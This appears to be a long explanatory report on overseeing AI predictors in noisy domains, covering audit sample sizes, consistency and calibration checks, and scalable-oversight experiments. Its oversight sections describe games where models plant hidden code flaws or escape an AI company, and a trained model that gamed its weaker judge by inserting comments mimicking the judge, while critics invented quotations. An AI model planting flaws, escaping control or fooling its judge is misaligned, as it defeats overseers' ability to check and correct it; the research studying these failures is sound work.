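The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whom to admit, and a standard risk score based on nine facts provided a comparison. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions were correct 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

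The doctors were no more accurate overall than the score. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. In the other 956, the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would not have changed the number of errors. The doctors clearly knew something that the nine facts left out. They may have known, for example, whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

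The result applies only to those nine inputs. An AI that read the full medical record and listened to the patient might have whatever information the doctors were using. The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, which is false for college advisers because their job is to change how students do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to advising. The statistical pattern it looks for is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it.

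Alur, Raghavan and Shah later used the same idea to choose which cases people should review (*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, 2024). They looked for groups whose cases algorithms can't tell apart but people can. Human judgment improved the predictions in some of these groups even though the algorithm was better on average, and they could identify the groups in advance. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to review patients in those groups and leave the rest to the algorithm.

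### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

On noisy tasks, many reviewers have the power to overrule an AI but are unable to improve its results. There can still be good reasons to give them that power.

A defendant may reasonably want a named person to give reasons for the decision and answer for it, even if that person is no more accurate than a formula. But an algorithm can weaken this accountability. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. Public pressure doesn't necessarily help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more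 likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct hardly changed.

Rare failures are a stronger reason, and here a small gap in ability does help. Suppose the AI in the loan example breaks down and does no better than a coin toss. If the bank notices and has its loan officers decide instead, accuracy during the repair is 68% rather than the usual 70%. On the task where an AI can do much better than people, the same switch would lower accuracy from 99% to 70%, and the organization would be under pressure to keep using a system it no longer trusted.

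This protection depends on people still being able to do the work themselves. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms because conditions change, but they warn that operators become passive once a machine is in charge. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned to judge calls before the risk score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would have caught the same errors. New staff may need to decide some cases before they see the score.

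## How many outcomes does it take to notice a worse AI?

Auditors may need thousands of outcomes to notice that an AI has become slightly worse at a noisy task. They have an advantage over people who review single decisions, because good and bad luck cancel out over a long record. But this happens slowly, and it takes longer for noisier tasks.

### The sample size for a small gap

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its new AI predicts repayment less accurately than its old one. Each system judges n different borrowers. If a system is right with probability p, luck makes its score vary, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The gap between the two scores therefore has a standard error, meaning the typical size of the luck in it, of

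√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

By convention, an auditor reports a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems differ by that much only 5% of the time. The auditor also wants a good chance, usually 80%, of catching a real gap. Observed gaps scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true gap, δ, must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

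n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

Telling 70% accuracy from 68% takes about 8,400 borrowers for each system (7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2176) / 0.02²). Telling 99% from 97% takes about 760. The gap is two points in both cases, but the noisy task needs eleven times as many outcomes. Even with these sample sizes, the audit misses a two-point gap one time in five.

Hospitals have the same difficulty identifying worse surgeons. Medical Xpress (2016) reports on an analysis in which English surgeons performed an average of 55 bowel operations each over three years. About 3% of these patients die within 90 days. With 55 cases, the analysis had only a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon with a raised death rate.

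The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test held only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An auditor who relied on them would need roughly three to six times as many cases as planned to get the expected precision.

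### Scoring both systems on the same cases

An auditor can save a lot of outcomes by giving both systems the same cases. The gap then comes entirely from the cases where they disagree, so only those add noise. The formula becomes

n = 2.8² × (disagreement rate − δ²) / δ².

If the 70% and 68% systems disagree on 20% of borrowers, the audit takes about 3,900 borrowers in total instead of 8,400 for each system.

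The saving is largest when the two systems are nearly identical. Suppose the clinic described earlier updates its AI and the error rate rises from 25% to 26%. Noticing this would take about 30,000 patients per version if each version were tested on different patients. If the two versions give different predictions for only 2% of patients, running both on the same patients cuts the number to about 1,600, so it's worth keeping the old version running after an update.

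Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and average its scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, scoring ten answers per question instead of one lowered the smallest gap a test could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Averaging reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not in the events it predicts, since an election happens only once however often an auditor asks the AI about it.

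### Applying this to the forecasting tournament

In the spring 2026 FutureEval season, Metaculus found the bot team 1.25 points behind the professionals over 99 shared questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That margin is about two standard errors, so one standard error was about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a typical variation of about 18 points from one question to the next. To confirm a true gap of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need

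2.8² × 18.2² / 1.25²,

or roughly 1,650 questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed many times by then. A single season can reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points.

### Waiting for the outcome

An auditor can't get outcomes sooner by asking the AI more questions. Even if the AI makes a thousand five-year forecasts today, the auditor must wait five years for final feedback on them. Some outcomes are never observed, and a bank, for example, doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

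Backtests avoid the wait for outcomes, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leaked answers make backtest results hard to trust.

Success on short-range questions, the obvious substitute, may not carry over to long-range ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 12 weeks of 1,339 American measles seasons and asked for a range of likely case counts for later weeks. More capable models did better at two weeks ahead but worse at 16 and 20 weeks. They tended to extend the early growth too far, so their high estimates were much too high when the outbreak faded. An auditor who checked only the two-week forecasts would have picked the wrong models for the longer ones.

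### Does such a small slant matter?

If an AI leans slightly in one direction, whether by accident or because someone intended it, the lean can go unseen for a long time when it is small compared with the noise. Such a lean may matter little if the AI makes few decisions, because it does little harm in any one of them. For example, an AI that is one percentage point less accurate and advises on 50 decisions a year makes one extra mistake every two years on average.

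The answer is much weaker if the AI makes many decisions. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases an audit needs, so the total number of extra mistakes by then doubles:

| Accuracy before and after | Cases needed for each system | Extra mistakes by then |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 97% | 760 | 15 |
| 70% and 68% | 8,400 | 170 |
| 70% and 69% | 33,000 | 330 |

The reply also fails if the errors are concentrated in the costliest cases. Suppose 1% of a bank's loans are 100 times larger than the others, so they make up about half of the money. If accuracy on those loans drops from 70% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by 0.2 points, and an auditor would need more than 800,000 loans for each system to notice. If the auditor looked at the large loans separately, about 90 would be enough.

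The choice of score matters for the same reason. When Merrill and colleagues turned the measles forecasts into answers to yes/no questions, the more capable models no longer looked worse. A yes/no question about whether cases will pass some threshold penalizes a slight overestimate as much as an enormous one.

### Consistency checks

An auditor can find some errors without any outcomes by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's return on the next day was to fall in various ranges, measured in units of its usual daily variation. In one especially bad case, the answers were:

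- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to its 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. At least one answer must be wrong, whatever the stock does. A gambler could buy $1 bets on the first two ranges for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 bet on the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the gambler collects a dollar and pays a dollar. Otherwise no one pays anything. The gambler keeps 3.34 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

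Andrews and Sarkar measured the largest guaranteed profit for 15 models. This measure clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores from the same forecasts separated only 32. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The method worked just as well on forecasts for 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, where an auditor would otherwise have nothing to score.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced the idea of using such checks on systems that people can't grade, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 real suspects, then changed the criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the record was worse. They could tell that something was wrong without knowing whether any suspect would reoffend. Harder checks caught more errors. GPT-4 gave badly mismatched answers to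 11% of pairs of opposite questions, but to 59% of the sets that tested Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A.

Some consistency checks track accuracy much better than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules on a small group of models. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of one rule about conditional probability correlated at 0.92 with the models' Brier scores. For the rule about opposite questions, tested on questions drawn from news articles, the correlation was −0.36, so the more consistent models were, if anything, less accurate. The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028.

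Passing the checks doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, since a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a language model that reconciled related forecasts from GPT-5.1 removed every violation the researchers measured, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Easy checks also become less useful as models improve, and most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) already did very well on two simple ones.

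These limits matter most when a model's estimates are slanted. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday scenarios. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models the average total was too high, by up to 17 percentage points, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. But the totals would also be too high if the models overrated whichever outcome the question mentioned. The test would also miss the optimism of a model that gave every doubtful project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, because those answers add up to 100%.

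### Calibration curves

A calibration curve can reveal that kind of slant, but it needs outcomes. The auditor groups forecasts by their stated probability and checks how often the events in each group happened. If events given 90% happen only 60% of the time, the forecasts are too high. The auditor doesn't need a second forecaster for comparison. Noise in the task doesn't count against the AI, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen 30% of the time.

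Large errors show up quickly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open mathematical problems and gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each. It solved nine, or 10%. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking, since it had usually given higher ones to the problems it solved.

Detecting a small calibration error takes about as many cases as detecting a small gap in accuracy. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), an average error of 2 percentage points takes more than 10,000 cases to detect. With fewer than 500 cases, an audit can reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Grouping forecasts can also hide errors, because forecasts of 71% that are too high and forecasts of 72% that are too low can cancel out. *T-Cal* (2022) proves that no number of cases is enough to rule out errors that alternate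 arbitrarily fast between too high and too low as the forecast increases.

A less skilled model can still be well calibrated. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### Reading the reasoning

An auditor can also read the AI's reasons for a forecast on the day the AI makes it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the written reasons of three AI forecasters alongside their probabilities.

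Sometimes the weak step is easy to see. Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 price data from Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s. Its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. But a reader who knows how the inflation ended is judging with hindsight, and following the trend would have been right on another series.

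Better evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its reasoning on several related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% on questions the small model had not seen, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning. So the reasoning contained clues to errors that the probabilities alone did not reveal, and a smaller model could use them. But the small model had trained on almost a year of questions with known outcomes, and the experiment didn't test whether a person reading the same reasoning could do as well.

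## Does oversight work better where the gap in ability is small?

Oversight often works better when the gap in ability is small, but experiments suggest that the gap matters less than how easily the overseer can check the work. Researchers usually study this by having a weaker AI model stand in for the human overseer of a stronger one. Some overseers in these experiments failed with a gap of a few points, while others succeeded with a very large one.

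### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. Each model played both roles against the other models. From the win rates, the researchers gave it one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, using the Elo scale from chess:

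overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Straight lines through the results let them estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 points ahead in general ability:

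| Game | Evader's aim | Overseer's job | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide that it is the killer | Find the killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Plant a hidden flaw in a program | Spot the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from an AI company in a role-play | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

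Debate scores far higher than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. The estimates also allow for oversight in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, and the chance of that generally falls as the total gap grows.

General ability helped the two sides by different amounts. In Debate and Wargames, it raised the overseer's rating but hardly changed the evader's. In Backdoor Code, it helped the evader much more. More capable models produced working flaws more often, though those flaws were no harder to spot.

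### When skill levels off

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off when extra ability no longer helps. They tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Ratings stopped rising once the models had found the perfect strategy, which is to reach totals of 1, 6, 11 and 16 on the way.

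The low-ceiling argument is strongest when the overseer and the AI are both past the point where skill levels off. A 400-point lead in general ability then gives the AI no further advantage in the game. If their ratings in the game are also equal, the overseer's chance of winning is 50% instead of 9%.

However, the ratings need not be equal. In the counting game, a perfect player who moves first always wins, so the rules can still favor one side after skill has stopped mattering. The contest between overseer and AI also has to level off, and a low ceiling on the underlying task doesn't guarantee that. An AI might predict loan repayments as well as anyone can while still getting better at hiding deliberate mistakes among those due to chance. The success rates in the table are based on the assumption of no levelling-off, so they don't show how oversight would work at a ceiling.

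### Training on a weaker model's labels

An overseer can also influence an AI by training it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn a task well from a weak model's flawed answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success as

gap recovered = (student's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (student's score with true labels − weak model's score).

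If the weak model scores 60%, and the student scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on true labels, the weak labels recover half of the 20-point gap.

On language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers could raise this to nearly 80%, even with the weakest supervisor, by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40% when the gap was small, but was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. Recovery improved when the researchers crossed a large gap in several smaller steps.

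The chess results fit the idea that a small gap makes oversight easier, but the results for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer do not. On that task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was trained with only somewhat more computing power than the supervisor.

Noise is a plausible cause, since people often disagree about which answer is better, but Burns and colleagues leave the cause open. Random errors in labels can do little harm because they tend to cancel out. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models trained on tasks with checkable answers, and corrupting up to 30% of their rewards made little difference in most settings. Some models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while others got worse at 50%. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous. For example, if a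 weak judge usually prefers the longer answer, a student can learn to prefer length.

Later work also suggests that noise doesn't rule out good recovery. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the problem with newer models. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on it for five days and recovered 97%.

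But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap each attempt recovered. Calculating that score requires the true labels, which an overseer facing a stronger AI may not have. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, performance improved by half a point, which could easily have been due to chance.

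True labels from a related task may be enough for an overseer. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a weak model's internal activity, which of its answers were right. They then trained the student only on the answers that looked most reliable. In one test on competition mathematics problems, the weak model solved 4% and the student began at 10.9%. Training on a random selection of the weak model's answers raised the student to 19.6%, and training on the filtered answers raised it to 22.0%. True answers would have raised it to 22.9%.

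The method also worked nearly as well as training on true answers for general knowledge and chess puzzles, but the filter became less reliable when applied to a different type of task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested it on questions with accepted answers. Someone using it to predict elections would also have to deal with sound forecasts that turn out wrong.

### Giving the judge some help

One-sided advice from an AI can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the gap in ability grew.

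Debate is meant to prevent this by having a second AI argue the other side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on people who were not experts in the topics. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve with a single adviser.

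Random guessing would score 50%, so most of that gain came from correcting false beliefs, and the final accuracy was still poor. Panels of people using weighted voting did better, reaching 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. Both models were much closer to the debaters in ability than the human participants were, so a smaller gap didn't reliably make debate more useful.

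*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In some trials, another copy of the strong model also assessed the answer, acting as a critic. The table shows the gap between the percentage of problems the strong model could solve alone and the percentage the judge could, and how much the critic improved the judge's score.

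| Task | Strong model and judge | Gap in problems solved | Improvement with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 9 points | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 9 points | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13 points | none |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 32 points | 15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 50 points | 14.0 points |

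Two of the five pairs of judge and critic had almost the same gap in ability but very different results, and the pair with the largest gap did well. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what they said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A useful critic could point to an input that made the program fail, which is much easier to check than the whole program. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

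The best way to help a judge may also depend on the gap in ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did about 3% worse for stronger ones.

### A judge that its student learned to fool

Judging an AI once is easier than training it on those judgments, because training rewards the AI for finding the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that.

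| Who decided the reward | Best accuracy in training |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| A program that compared the final answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell from that peak. It had learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. It was doing this in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

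The gap in ability mattered here. A deliberately weakened judge failed sooner, though an extra round of argument partly made up for this. But the ordinary judge also failed against a model whose best accuracy was only about 6 points above its own. Critics learned to exaggerate minor faults, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations. In early trials without a word limit, critics won almost every case by writing at length.

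### How many expert labels can a weaker judge replace?

An auditor might try to save money by having a model grade thousands of answers and paying experts to grade only a few. The expert grades are necessary because a judge weaker than the systems it grades can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 70% of yes/no questions right. System A gets the same questions right plus enough others to reach 80%, and system B reaches 90% in the same way. A agrees with the judge on 90% of questions and B on 80%, so the judge gives B a lower grade even though B is the better system.

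Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much such a judge can save after the auditor has corrected its bias. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, then

expert labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × expert labels needed without it.

When the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, ρ² provably cannot exceed one half. Even unlimited free judgments therefore replace at most half of the expert labels.

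The saving can be much smaller on a noisy task, even when the gap is small. In the earlier example, a loan officer is right 68% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and they disagree on 20% of loans. If the auditor grades the AI by whether the officer agrees with it, ρ² is only about 0.03, so the officer's opinions would reduce the number of repayment outcomes the auditor needs by about 3%. Both are wrong on 21% of the loans, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

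The limit on savings doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

### When a program can check the answer

In mathematics, AI is far ahead of most people, yet a person can verify its work without matching its skill. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is or how they found the proof.

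Suppose an AI finds a new algorithm for attacking a type of encryption and writes a formal proof that the algorithm works within a certain number of steps. If the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, a reader who could never have found the algorithm can rely on the proof after confirming that the formal statement matches the AI's claim.

After Lean checked the proof, cryptographers would still have to judge whether the attack threatens encryption that people now use and how soon someone might improve it. Their forecast would be much harder to check than the proof.

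Easy checks on software are usually less complete. In the Backdoor Code game, the sabotaged program had to pass all of the original program's tests, so those tests could not reveal the flaw. An overseer can rely on an easy check only for the properties it covers.

### Headroom or checking?

Headroom and the cost of checking can combine in four ways:

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
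| **Small headroom** | Reading clear handwritten digits | Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again |
| **Large headroom** | Proving a theorem in Lean | Writing a million lines of code |

People read clear digits almost perfectly and can check a machine's reading at a glance, so oversight is easy. A million lines of code, an example from Burns and colleagues, is hard to oversee because AI can write far more than a person can read, and passing tests doesn't rule out a hidden flaw.

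The other two examples separate the factors and suggest that headroom is the less important one. Predicting arrests seems harder to oversee than proving theorems, even though people given a few relevant facts come close to the software's accuracy. A court has to wait years to learn whether a prediction was right, and most judges in the large bail study described earlier made the results worse when they overruled the software. An overseer can reject a false proof in Lean on the day it arrives, even if the theorem is far beyond their ability to discover.

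Most of the experiments suggest that having something to check matters more than the size of the gap. Critics helped across a 50-point gap when they gave the judge something to check, but made little or no difference across some much smaller gaps. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training with a simple answer checker worked better than training with a judge that could solve two thirds of the problems. Headroom matters more when an overseer has only judgment to rely on, as with the weakened judge and the one-sided advisers.

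This comparison is indirect, because none of these experiments varied headroom and the difficulty of checking separately. Most also used questions with definite answers. On noisy tasks, how hard it is to check the AI depends largely on how quickly outcomes arrive and how many there are. A lender that makes one-month loans can therefore audit its AI far sooner than a government using five-year forecasts of war, even if both AIs have the same small lead over people.

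## How can a domain be tested?

A research team can use seven steps to test whether people are close to the limit in a domain and whether they could oversee an AI there. No single step is conclusive, mainly because the limit is nearly always unknown and a wrong estimate of it can look well supported.

### Step 1: Fix the task and the overseer

The team should first write down the decision, the inputs, the measure of success and who will oversee the AI, because small changes in wording can change the result. Early research on human movement concluded that an ideal predictor could correctly predict a person's location more than 90% of the time. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016) argues that this figure mostly reflects people staying where they are. It puts the limit at about 71% when the task is to predict the next place a person goes.

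The choice of cases matters as much as the wording. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested a standard model of how people choose among three moves in a game they have never played. In one collection of games, the model was wrong 49% of the time and the lowest achievable error was about 41%, which left about 8 points of room to improve. In another, it was wrong 28% of the time and the lowest achievable error was about 27%, which left about 1 point. A team should therefore test people and AI on the kind of cases the AI will handle in practice.

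The description of the overseer should list their tools, including the version of any AI assistant, so that better assistants don't keep raising the "human" score.

### Step 2: Bracket the ceiling

The best system we know of shows that at least its level of performance is achievable. Showing that nothing could do better is harder, and is easiest when the same case comes up many times. Fudenberg and colleagues used data in which 179 students put a value on the same 50 lotteries. The best prediction for each lottery is the average of the students' answers, so the spread around that average is the lowest error possible for anyone who knows only the lottery. Loan applicants and patients rarely match so exactly, which makes this method harder to apply to them.

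When there are no exact repeats, the team can use repeated judgments or soft labels, with the corrections described earlier. Datasets often have one to five raters per item, but Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that reliable results often require more than ten. Even a large panel measures only the raters' doubts, and a machine may detect something they miss.

The evidence often leaves a wide range for the highest achievable accuracy. In *BER-PEF*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied records of people checking in at places in New York. The best system known picks the next place correctly from 497 possibilities 61% of the time, and nothing rules out a ceiling of 100%. Like Renggli and colleagues, they tested estimators by adding known amounts of noise to the answers, which exposes bad estimators but doesn't narrow this range.

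### Step 3: Measure the best people

Published human scores depend heavily on who took the test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* collects many of these scores. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, online workers scored 34.5%, while the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On a set of competition math problems, one computer science student scored 40% and one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The lab cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that most human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support a comparison with AI.

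Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, describe a claim of better-than-human image recognition that was based on a single human annotator. They recommend giving people and machines matching cases, running a small pilot, and avoiding conditions that handicap one side, such as fatigue or blurry images on a small screen. They also advise researchers to report how many people took part, how expert they were and how much their scores varied, and not to use their own team members as participants.

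Whom to recruit depends on the purpose of the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which suits a comparison between AI and people in general. An oversight test needs the people who would do the overseeing, working in teams if they normally would. Sherburn came closer to this in *TasteVal* by recruiting specialists and paying each one to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The specialists had the same computing budget and AI coder as the models.

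*TasteVal* then used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. On a noisy task, that would reward luck. Suppose ten people each have a 67% chance of being right on any case, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 cases, the best of the ten will typically score about 74%. The team can avoid this by choosing the best people on one set of cases and scoring them on another, as Metaculus does when it picks its team of bots.

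### Step 4: Compute the share people achieve

Fudenberg and colleagues call a model's share of the achievable improvement its completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − irreducible error).

The baseline is a naive rule, which for the lotteries was that people value a lottery at its average payout. This rule had a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model that allows for people misjudging probabilities, had an error of 67.38, and the floor was 65.58. The theory is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%, complete. Its predictions were often well off, but almost none of the remaining error could be avoided without knowing more about each student. Of the models tested on how people invent "random" coin flips, the best was only 24% complete.

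The same formula works with people in place of the model. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time, skilled people 33% and the best possible predictor 30%, people achieve (50 − 33) / (50 − 30), or 85%, of the possible improvement. That figure is sensitive to both of the other numbers:

| Baseline error | Irreducible error | Share people achieve with 33% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 30% | 85% |
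| 50% (tossing a coin) | 20% | 57% |
| 36% (always predicting the commoner outcome) | 30% | 50% |
| 36% (always predicting the commoner outcome) | 20% | 19% |

The best simple rule is usually the fairer baseline, because following it takes no skill. The team should calculate the share at both ends of the bracket from step 2. It should also report the gap in percentage points, because 50% and 85% in the table both leave only 3 points of headroom.

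Sometimes a short formula is nearly complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several such cases, including the average rate of cooperation in a repeated game. Anyone who uses such a formula is also close to the ceiling, so the team should test people with and without it.

### Step 5: See whether stronger models level off

If people are near the ceiling, AI models should improve until they are slightly better than people and then stop. The team can test this by running successive models on new cases. Each model needs a setup that brings out its full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that a model's score can vary greatly with the prompts, tools and supporting software used. Scores may therefore level off only because the testers kept using a poor setup.

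Research on human movement shows how steps 2 and 5 can support each other and both be wrong. Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used three months of phone records from 50,000 people to estimate the entropy of each person's movements, which measures uncertainty in bits. The typical value was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places. A result called Fano's inequality converts the entropy S and the number of places N into the highest possible accuracy, Π:

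S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). For 0.8 bits and 50 places, Π is about 93%, which was also the typical limit in their data. They called it a fundamental limit.

Later work seemed to confirm this. *Approaching the Limit of Predictability in Human Mobility* applied the method to 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and found a limit of 88%. Markov chains, which predict the next place from only the last one or few, reached 87% on one type of journey. They reached 95% on another, which should have raised doubts about the limit. Giving the chains a longer memory didn't help, so they appeared to have reached the limit.

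Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, then calculated the limit in the same way for three more detailed sets of location records and tried neural networks that can use much older movements:

| Where people lived | Claimed limit | Best Markov chain | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 47% | 76% |
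| Lake Geneva region | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing | 43% | 40% | 70% |

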